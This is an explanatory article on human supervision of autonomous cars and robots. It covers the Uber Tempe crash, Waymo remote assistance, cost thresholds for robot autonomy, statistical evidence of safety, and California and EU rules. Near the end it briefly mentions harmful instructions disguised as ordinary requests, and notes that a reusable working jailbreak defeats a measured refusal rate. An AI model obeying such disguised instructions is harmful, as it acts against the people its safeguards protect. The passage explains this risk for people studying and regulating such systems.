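| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
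| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Began to steer |

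The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The system had detected her in plenty of time, but it discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her. So it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, when she was walking across the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

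The report's figures allow a rough estimate of what this cost. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began and was moving at 19.3 metres per second. If it had braked at once at the system's limit of 7 m/s², its speed at impact would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or about 18 mph. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have been just enough to stop it in time. Both estimates assume that the brakes reach full force instantly, so a real car would have been going somewhat faster.

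### How one person became the last safeguard

The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact if she had been paying attention. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

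She had completed a three-week course, had been round the same loop 73 times with the system driving, and had received an award for her performance. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alert, but before the crash the car gave none until the last 0.2 seconds. Even the best-prepared drivers in Ebnali and colleagues' experiment took an average of 2.83 seconds to respond to their first critical request.

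Uber had removed several other protections. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Managers could have used a camera facing the driver's seat to check whether operators were paying attention, but they rarely did.

The car, a Volvo, also came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because there was no way to prioritize conflicting braking commands. But Uber did not fully replace Volvo's emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in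 the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

The NTSB found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency contributed to the crash. Afterwards, Uber put a second person back in the cars, monitored operators' attention in real time and allowed the system to brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving.

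One crash can't show how often supervision fails, because nobody investigates most of the accidents that supervisors prevent. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the others, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one. That takeover may well have prevented a worse crash, but it was recorded as a collision.

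### When the car asks for help

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. When a car meets a confusing situation, such as a blocked road, it requests help from a remote assistant, who can answer a question, tell the car to use a particular lane or suggest a path. According to Waymo, the car continues to drive itself and can reject the suggestion. This avoids much of the problem Bainbridge described, because nobody has to watch an uneventful road waiting for a failure. But the car has to handle emergencies by itself. A remote assistant can't prevent a crash like the one in Tempe, because the car would have to recognise the danger and request help in time.

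Because cars need help only occasionally, a small staff can support a large fleet. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This works as long as the cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the lights were out, but that some stopped to request confirmation, and the surge of requests created a backlog that added to the congestion.

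Suppose one car in ten asks for help at the same moment, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Seventy assistants can answer 140 requests a minute, so the last of the 300 cars would wait more than two minutes. That delay might be acceptable in a car park, but not in the middle of a junction or in the path of a fire engine. Companies therefore have to plan for events that affect many cars at once, as well as for the average number of requests.

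Assistants can also give wrong answers. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped and prompted an assistant to say whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with its warning signals on. Federal investigators reported that the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Stopping was correct, so the assistant's answer made the car less safe. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the human always answers correctly.

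### Search robots with and without an operator

If people sometimes make a robot less safe or less effective, it may be better to let the robot work alone. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) examined this in 16 search missions modelled on a robotics competition. The robots had to find objects such as ropes, drills and dummies representing survivors.

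The researchers first analysed four hour-long missions in caves. The operator had steered robots directly for less than 4% of the time, which suggested that the robots might manage without any direction. They then ran 12 half-hour missions on an outdoor course, in six pairs. In the first mission of each pair, the operator could direct the robots however they liked. In the second, the robots explored the same course by themselves. Each mission had 16 objects to find:

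| Course and operator | Found with an operator directing | Found by robots exploring alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

The published total for the robots alone is 81, which seems to include two objects that the operator confirmed after time had run out.

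Most of the difference came from one pair of missions. An obstacle on course 2 created a narrow gap, and the robots exploring alone failed to search most of the area beyond it. The operator said that a couple of waypoints would probably have got them going again. In the other five pairs, the robots with an operator found 76 objects and the robots alone found 72.

Directing the robots also took attention away from other work. The robots' object detectors raised many false alarms, so the operator had to check every find. Operators took an average of 103 seconds to look at a new find while directing the robots, compared with 68 seconds when the robots explored alone. They also reported a significantly higher mental load when directing. However, the directed mission always came first, so operators already knew the course when the robots explored alone, which may explain part of the difference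 in speed.

Some takeovers did harm. One operator said that on an earlier cave mission, not one of the 16, the team lost confidence in the robots and took control, causing the robots to roll over and damage their hardware. Another admitted intervening more often because of a bad mood. After watching the robots work alone, operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less. Intervening less was reasonable on most of these courses, but at the narrow gap they would have needed to step in quickly.

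The experiment gives little evidence about safety. Safety staff used the emergency stop or recorded a fall twice in the directed missions and three times in the others, too few events to support the 34% reduction that Robinson and colleagues report. Only two operators took part, each with about 100 hours of experience. Even when the robots explored alone, the operator confirmed their finds and a person with an emergency stop followed each robot. The comparison therefore shows what happens when people stop directing capable robots but continue to watch them, and doesn't test robots without supervision.

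### When supervision adds safety

Supervision can prevent harm only if the person has time to act. Zhang et al. (2019) divide a driver's takeover into noticing the signal, understanding it, choosing a response, getting hands and feet into position, and steering or braking. Some robot failures leave no time for any of this. If the bowl robot lets go of a bowl 30 centimetres above the table, the bowl lands about a quarter of a second later.

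Bainbridge argued that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if designers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system. Sometimes the machine should overrule the person. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes a system on F-16 fighter jets that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it level and pulls up. The system acts only after a pilot would normally have reacted, so it rarely interferes, and it has been credited with saving 13 pilots. Requiring a person's approval works better for slower decisions, such as planning a route.

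The person must also be able to see that something is wrong. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it suddenly can't, which is why Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". In the search missions, the robots did not report motor faults to the operator, who found out only by checking on a robot and seeing that it hadn't moved. The Tempe car's sudden changes of classification were a clear sign of trouble, but the car did not alert the operator to them. An alert at every change would have produced many false alarms, so designers would have to work out which changes matter.

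A supervisor needs enough to do to stay attentive, but not so much that they fall behind. Robinson and colleagues cite research suggesting that one person can manage about four to eight robots that work partly by themselves. That range can't be a general rule, since it depends on how often the robots need help and how quickly they need it. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers, reports that people take longer to resume control when they are doing other tasks. It also describes an experiment in which people who felt they were contributing too little intervened more often than necessary. Giving a bored supervisor more robots may therefore reduce unnecessary takeovers but delay necessary ones.

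Finally, the supervisor needs working controls and the authority to intervene. On course 2, the operator watching the robots explore alone could see what they needed but was not allowed to help, and the robots found half as many objects as before. In workplaces, the pressure not to intervene may be less explicit. A supervisor may hesitate to press the stop button, even when the rules allow it, if the company counts every stop as lost production. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that drivers of partly automated cars, by contrast, have the authority to take over and the legal responsibility for what happens, but often lack the training and information to use that authority well.

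## Can the safe level of autonomy be calculated?

Supervision takes a person's time, and it prevents harm only when the robot would otherwise have failed. The simplest way to decide whether a robot should act alone is to weigh the time a person would spend helping against the harm that help would prevent on average.

### The cost of asking and the cost of failing

Suppose a robot succeeds at a task with probability p and each failure costs C. Asking a person costs c, and the person always gets the task right. The average costs are:

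Acting alone: (1 − p) × C
Asking: c

Acting alone is cheaper if (1 − p) × C is less than c, which rearranges to

p > 1 − c/C

If asking a supervisor a question costs 50 cents in staff time and a failure costs $5, the robot has to succeed more than 90% of the time for acting alone to be worthwhile. If a failure costs $50,000, it has to succeed more than 99.999% of the time. The same robot could therefore be reliable enough to stack plastic bowls alone but far too unreliable to carry a pan of hot oil past a child.

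Supervisors also make mistakes. If the supervisor fails with probability e, asking costs c + e × C on average, and the reliability the robot needs to act alone drops to 1 − e − c/C. With a 50-cent question (c) and a $50 failure (C), the robot needs 99% reliability if the supervisor is perfect but only 97% if the supervisor is wrong 2% of the time.

### What a 96% success rate allows

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a vision-language-action (VLA) model in November 2026 that Google DeepMind calls its most capable. The company had tested it on humanoid robots at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in designated containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The project is still a proof of concept.

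If a question costs 50 cents, a robot with a 96% success rate should work alone only when a failure costs less than 0.50 / 0.04 = $12.50. Whether bracket sorting meets this condition depends on what happens to a misplaced bracket. The following costs are illustrative. If a worker always notices the mistake and corrects it for $3, failures cost an average of 12 cents per bracket, and asking would be a waste of money. But suppose one failure in 100 goes unnoticed and stops the production line, at a cost of $5,000. The average failure then costs

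0.99 × $3 + 0.01 × $5,000 ≈ $53

and the threshold rises to about 99.1%, which the robot doesn't reach. Nearly all of the $53 comes from the rare failure, and a trial could easily miss it. In a test with 500 brackets, the robot would misplace about 20, and there would be an 82% chance that none of those mistakes stopped the line (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

The success rate is also uncertain. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the line speed. If the robots placed 960 of 1,000 brackets correctly, the true rate is probably between 95% and 97%, but if they placed 24 of 25, it could be anywhere from 80% to 99.9%.

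Bracket sorting was one of the model's better results. Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives its success rates on three household tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* has figures for the previous model, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026. The last column applies the cost rule to each task, again with a 50-cent question:

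| Task | Model | Success rate | Work alone if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting brackets | 2.5 | 96% | $12.50 |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 2.5 | 93% | $7.14 |
| Taking down a hanging mug | 2.5 | 75% | $2.00 |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 2.5 | 52% | $1.04 |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 2 | 92% | $6.25 |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 2 | 36% | $0.78 |

A robot that can take out a light bulb 92% of the time can put one in only 36% of the time, so setting one level of autonomy for all of the robot's tasks would make little sense. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes robots running the July model as slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks. But progress is fast. The model that Google DeepMind used as a baseline for version 2.5 never closed the toolbox lid, so a permission based on last year's figures could soon be far too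 strict.

### Learning which situations need a person

Success rates also vary within a task. A delivery robot might open 95% of the doors on a campus, including every push door, but fail at every pull door. It should call someone at each pull door, but its average would make it look fit to open doors alone.

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a robot that learns from people's responses how much help it needs in each situation. It has four levels of autonomy:

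- Level 0: a person performs the action.
- Level 1: the robot asks for approval before it acts.
- Level 2: the robot acts while a person watches and can override it.
- Level 3: the robot acts with nobody involved.

People first decide which levels of autonomy to allow for each action in each situation. The robot then chooses an action and a level together, looking for the plan with the lowest total cost, including people's time. It bases this choice on estimates of how likely a person is to approve, refuse or override each action, and updates them after every response.

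Here is how that might work at a door, with invented costs. Calling a person to open the door costs 6, asking for approval costs 2, and the robot opening it costs 1. If the person refuses, they have to come and open the door themselves. When the chance of approval is a, asking for approval costs an average of

2 + a × 1 + (1 − a) × 6 = 8 − 5a

This is less than 6 if a is above 0.4. Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 50%, as though it had already had one approval and one refusal. Asking then costs 5.5, so it asks. After ten refusals at red doors, its estimate for red doors is 1 in 12 and asking costs 7.6, so it calls a person straight away. After ten approvals at green doors, asking costs 3.4. Opening a green door at level 3 would cost only 1, but the robot has to get a person's permission before it tries a level that people haven't allowed, a restriction that Basich and colleagues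 call gated exploration.

They define the robot's competence as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given perfect knowledge of how the person would respond. They prove that the robot eventually finds this level if it keeps encountering every situation, and if people respond consistently and are willing to allow the levels between its starting point and its competence.

In one simulation, a robot delivered packages across a campus with busy crossings and coloured doors. It could see the colours, but their meaning varied between buildings. At crossings and doors, people initially allowed only levels 0 and 1. The share of actions at each level changed as the robot repeated the same delivery:

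| Delivery | Person acts | Robot asks for approval | Person watches | Robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| After 25 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| After 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| After 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

After about 275 responses from people, the robot was choosing the best level of autonomy in nearly all the situations it still encountered. When the start and destination changed each time, it took about 375 responses and 450 deliveries to do this across the whole campus.

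In another simulation, a car pulled into the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction. The car had to ask for approval before pulling out. Stopping in the oncoming lane to wait for an answer would have been dangerous, so the researchers allowed only human control or supervised driving there. With fewer than 60 responses, the car learned the best level of autonomy for almost 90% of situations, and it eventually passed the obstruction with no human involvement.

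These results show that the method can learn quickly from consistent feedback, but not how well it would work with real supervisors, because Basich and colleagues left experiments with people for future work.

### Competence in the eyes of a supervisor

With this method, the robot doesn't need to know why a person has restricted it. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of black ice that a robot's sensors can't detect. A person who knows about the ice can forbid unsupervised travel on that pavement, and the robot will comply. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) makes such restrictions a strict condition on planning, so the robot never uses a forbidden level of autonomy, however much more efficient it would be.

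If the robot can't tell push doors from pull doors, a supervisor's correct answers look random to it. The robot then settles on a low level of autonomy for all doors, which is safe but wastes people's time. The later version of the method looks for features of the situation that would explain the answers, so the robot can treat the two types of door differently.

The method's main weakness is that it measures what the supervisor believes about the robot, so, as Basich and colleagues acknowledge, the system is only as competent as the person thinks it is. A supervisor who approves everything without looking would teach the robot that it can do everything, because the robot receives the same signal from a careless approval as from a careful one. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) partly addresses this by making the result of a robot's proposal depend on the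 person's attention as well as their answer. The robot could fall back on a safe default when attention is low, but this would work only if it could measure attention reliably.

The proof also assumes that the robot's abilities eventually stop changing. Once the robot reaches level 3, people stop giving feedback, so if its gripper wears out or an update makes it worse, it has no new responses to learn from and stays at level 3. Detecting such a decline would require the same random checks that would reveal missed failures in a fleet.

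### Proving that a failure is rare

A threshold of 99.999% is useful only if someone can show that a robot has reached it. Robots trained with a method called RL-100 completed all 1,000 of their test attempts across eight tasks. That record supports a failure rate of at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If asking a person a question costs 50 cents, that rate would justify letting the robots work alone when a failure costs less than about $167. To justify it when a failure costs $50,000, the robots would need about 300,000 successes in a row. A single robot making one attempt a minute, day and night, would need almost seven months to do that.

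Deaths on the road are much rarer still. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans were then dying in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If cars have a death rate of r per mile, the probability of no deaths in n miles is

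e^(−rn)

To rule out a rate as high as r with 95% confidence, this probability has to be 5% or less. Solving for n gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving at 25 miles per hour without ever stopping would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than people takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock estimated that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than human drivers', the cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement.

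### What robotaxis have shown

Waymo's driverless taxis had covered about 127 million miles by the end of September 2025. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have averaged about 1.4 deaths over that distance, with a 25% chance of none. Even a record of no deaths would therefore have been weak evidence that the taxis were less deadly than human drivers.

The record also depends on which deaths are counted. By then, Waymo cars had been in two fatal crashes. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car. In Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, and another driver then hit the motorcyclist. If only deaths caused by Waymo's software count, the total is arguably zero. But the human rate of 1.09 includes every death regardless of fault, so a like-for-like comparison has to include both. With two deaths, the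 cars would need about 578 million miles to pass the test. If each car drives 150 miles a day, Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 cars would take almost three years to drive the remaining distance.

Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting injuries, which are far more common than deaths. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles with human crashes in the same areas. They used police records and mileage data, left out motorways, and adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drove most. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims. Insurance claims are a useful check because they depend on who was liable.

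Errors in the method are unlikely to explain all of these large differences. But Kusano and colleagues worked for Waymo. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so the researchers also had to estimate how many human crashes were missing from the data for the less serious injuries. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

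Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, has long argued that fewer minor crashes don't prove that there will be fewer deaths. Software could avoid nearly all the common mistakes that people make and still, very occasionally, make a deadly one that no person would. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but still little evidence on deaths. We can't infer much about household robots from either result, because they haven't been used on a comparable scale and there is no agreed record of how often people injure one another doing household chores.

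### Where the calculation stops

All of these calculations treat the robot as the same machine throughout. Strictly, a software update resets the count to zero. This seems excessive for a small change, so engineers might give old miles a reduced weight instead. Suppose a fleet drives 13.7 million miles a month, about what 3,000 cars would cover at 150 miles a day. The software changes every month, and each update reduces the value of all earlier miles by 20%. The total evidence can then never exceed

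13.7 million / 0.2 ≈ 68 million miles

so the fleet would never reach 275 million, however long it drove. If each update reduced the value by only 5%, the limit would be 274 million. The conclusion depends almost entirely on that percentage, and engineers would have to choose it largely by judgment.

Identical robots also tend to fail together. If 1,000 robots each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, there will be one failure a day on average. Independent failures would be spread fairly evenly, and a small repair team could handle them. But if the robots share a fault that appears only in certain conditions, they might all work for years and then all fail on the same morning. The average would be the same, but the harm could be much greater, since a hospital can cope with one stopped robot more easily than with all of them stopping at once. The cost threshold doesn't account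 for this because it is calculated for each failure separately.

Shared faults weaken the evidence as well. If the results of m robots on the same day have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent trials. With 1,000 robots and a correlation of just 0.01, that is 1,000 / 10.99, or about 91.

Relying on a failure rate also means assuming that nobody is trying to make the robot fail. Google DeepMind has released a test with hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as ordinary requests. 凤凰网科技 reports that the company's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model. But someone who finds an instruction that works can reuse it, and the failure rate could then be close to 100%.

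Another difficulty is that the person who chooses C may not be the one who bears it. Suppose a delivery company's robots share the pavement with pedestrians, and a collision costs $50,000 in total, of which the company expects to pay a tenth. If each question costs 50 cents, the company would require 99.99% reliability based on its own costs, but 99.999% if it counted everyone's. It would therefore accept ten times as many collisions. Making the company pay in full would correct its calculation, but pedestrians would still be taking a risk they hadn't agreed to, for someone else's delivery.

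Finally, someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable, because data can't determine that. *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* (2023) separates a robot's estimate of its own performance from the standard for acceptable performance. The robot needs both to judge whether it is good enough, but better data improves only the estimate.

This decision remains even if we put a price on harm. In 2024, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million. If each question a robot asks costs 50 cents, that figure would let the robot act alone as long as fewer than one attempt in 27 million killed someone. A fleet that did a billion tasks a year could meet this standard and still cause about 36 deaths a year. Some people would accept that if human workers caused more deaths doing the same tasks. Others would object to any deaths caused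 to save 50 cents per task, and a more precise value of p wouldn't settle the argument. Legal safety targets can settle it for practical purposes, but people still have to choose those targets.

### Should autonomy rise automatically?

If C and c stay fixed, the cost rule gives a robot more autonomy whenever p rises above the threshold, without anyone having to make a new decision.

A fixed rule treats similar robots alike, regardless of a manager's enthusiasm or a supervisor's bad mood. It also still applies after a robot is approved, so a robot that gets worse loses its permission. And if a driverless taxi injures far fewer people than a human driver, keeping it off the road until everyone feels comfortable means that more people get hurt.

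A robot can also gain autonomy without a rise in p, because supervisors who rarely step in lose practice, which raises their error rate, e. If a question costs 50 cents, a failure costs $50, and the supervisor is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 98%, so a robot that succeeds 96% of the time has to ask. If lack of practice raises the supervisor's error rate to 5%, the threshold falls to 94%, and the same robot can work alone. The supervisor then gets even less practice, which makes the change hard to reverse. The formula is correct at each step, since a less accurate supervisor is less worth asking, but it doesn't include the option of retraining the supervisor.

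An automatic rule also reduces the evidence it relies on. When a robot starts working alone, people see fewer of its failures, so the estimate of p becomes less certain just as more depends on it. The rule could keep using an old estimate long after the robot's surroundings have changed.

These problems seem tolerable when mistakes are minor and easy to correct. If a robot sorting brackets alone starts to misplace them, the factory will find out soon enough, and the loss will be small. But when a failure could kill someone, the first sign that p was wrong might be a death, so automatically giving the robot more autonomy is much harder to defend.

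A safer arrangement would lower a robot's autonomy automatically when the evidence got worse, as the *ARC* proposal for deployed robots requires, but raise it only with a person's approval, as in gated exploration. The person would need to see how uncertain the success rate was, and the rule should use the bottom of the plausible range instead of the average. For a robot that had placed 24 of 25 brackets correctly, the rule would use 80% instead of 96%. Until further trials narrowed the range, the robot could work alone only if a failure cost less than $2.50.

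## Who sets the limits today, and by what rules?

If a robot should gain autonomy only with a person's approval, someone needs the authority to approve it. A state agency has that authority over driverless taxis in California. For factory robots in Europe, manufacturers mostly decide for themselves whether a product meets the legal safety requirements. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which surgical robots companies may sell in the United States, and senior defence officials review the country's autonomous weapons. These decision-makers limit different things, and they rarely require a robot to reach a specific success rate.

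### Permits for driverless taxis

The SAE levels describe how a car and its driver divide the work, but a permit determines where the car may drive itself. In California, the manufacturer proposes an operating domain, including the roads, speeds and weather, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether to approve it. The agency adopted stricter rules in April 2026, which it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

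In California, a manufacturer tests first with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to offer a commercial service. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and company are ready. Under the California DMV rules, a car's test miles must cover its whole intended operating domain, so a company that tests only on flat, sunny streets can't qualify to operate on foggy hills.

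An average American drives 50,000 miles in about four years. If a car covers that distance without a certain kind of accident, the true rate of such accidents is probably below one in 17,000 miles (3 / 50,000). Driving 50,000 miles is enough to expose a car that often makes dangerous mistakes, but provides very weak evidence about serious crashes. Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths requires 275 million miles, 5,500 times as far. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on its judgment of the safety case.

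A company that wants a wider domain has to apply for it. In November 2025, the DMV allowed Waymo to drive without a human driver across much of the Bay Area and Southern California. A separate agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may charge passengers. Cities have much less power. In August 2023, the commission let Waymo and its rival Cruise offer paid rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, although city officials objected.

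Less than two months later, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over, which normally makes a stopped car safer, and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so in effect the DMV moved it back to the first phase.

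Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can also impose smaller restrictions, including limits on a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars operate, according to CDLLife. Local emergency officials can declare temporary no-go areas. Inside Global Tech explains that since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. The DMV can therefore get evidence of a problem before anyone is hurt, and it can restrict cars without banning them altogether, for instance by keeping them off wet roads.

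### European rules for machines that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. The EU has moved that date only once, by six days, when it corrected a mistake in 2023, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) confirms that recent delays to the EU's AI Act did not affect the date. The regulation covers most working robots but excludes road vehicles, military machines and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories.

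It has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can work at different levels of autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software that performs a safety function must record its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make sure the records are kept for a year. During learning, neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. The bowl robot could therefore learn a deeper grip from its supervisor's corrections, but it would not be allowed to learn to save time by swinging an arm through the space where people stand.

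Once someone gives a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and the machine must not drop what it is holding. Cutting the bowl robot's power during a handover would break this rule if the bowl fell. A manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, and the stop may trigger protective movements. These provisions could allow for a humanoid that has to balance before it can switch off, but its manufacturer would still have to show that the fallback works.

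Robots that move around by themselves generally need a "supervisory function", which sends information to a remote supervisor and lets them only stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position. The robot must not be able to operate unless this function is active. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, because the robot must alert them to danger. The regulation also requires designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", the problem Bainbridge described. The weakness is that the supervisor depends on the robot to warn them in time, which the Uber car in Tempe did not do.

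Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. An outside body has to check only six categories, listed in a European Parliament summary of the law. Two cover self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions. A neural network that stops the bowl robot when someone comes too close could need an outside check. The VLA probably doesn't need one if it only chooses grips and a conventional controller limits speed and force, even though the VLA makes most of the decisions.

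Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a robot that keeps learning after it is sold, but it is less clear whether it covers one that learned in the laboratory and has run the same policy since. If it doesn't, the special requirements won't apply to many robots with learned policies.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

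Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that supervisors can understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its decisions and bring it to a safe halt. Supervisors must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

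These duties would have applied to high-risk AI in machinery from August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14 and delayed the duties for other products. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Cooley, a law firm, explains that the change saves manufacturers from having to comply with two overlapping laws. The dates for high-risk systems now depend on the type of robot:

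| Type of robot | Source of the oversight duties | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory or delivery robot | Requirements the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2027, under Article 14 | By 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot | Article 14 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Robot with a use the Act lists as high-risk, such as evaluating workers | Article 14 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

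From January 2027, factory robots will have to meet the new rules on stopping and supervision, but for up to 18 months manufacturers won't have to do anything specific about people relying too much on the robots.

Older designs are also exempt. A company that sells at least one surgical robot of a given model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design. This spares hospitals from replacing equipment, but gives the company a reason to delay a major safety improvement or describe it as minor. Regulators will have to decide whether retraining a robot's policy counts as a significant change.

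Even when Article 14 applies, it guarantees only that supervision is possible. A company could provide good controls and training and still have a supervisor who, like the operator in Tempe, is looking at a phone. Article 14 does not specify a test of whether supervision works, but a regulator could require one in which the robot fails without warning and someone records how often the supervisor notices.

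### Standards for factory robots and humanoids

Laws like the Machinery Regulation state what a machine must achieve, and technical standards supply the details. Companies can usually choose whether to follow a standard, but if the EU has officially recognised it, products that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the law.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its installation and use. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the previous version, from 2011, required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists other changes, including cybersecurity requirements and a test of the maximum force a robot can exert, which helps determine its safety class.

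IBF Solutions lists some of the requirements in Part 2. Every installation needs an emergency stop, a protective stop that protective devices can trigger, and a reduced-speed setting of at most 250 millimetres per second. At that speed, an arm moves 25 centimetres in the second it might take someone to notice it and step back. The protective stop has to meet a higher reliability standard than the emergency stop (SIL 2 instead of SIL 1), presumably because it has to work even when no one notices the danger.

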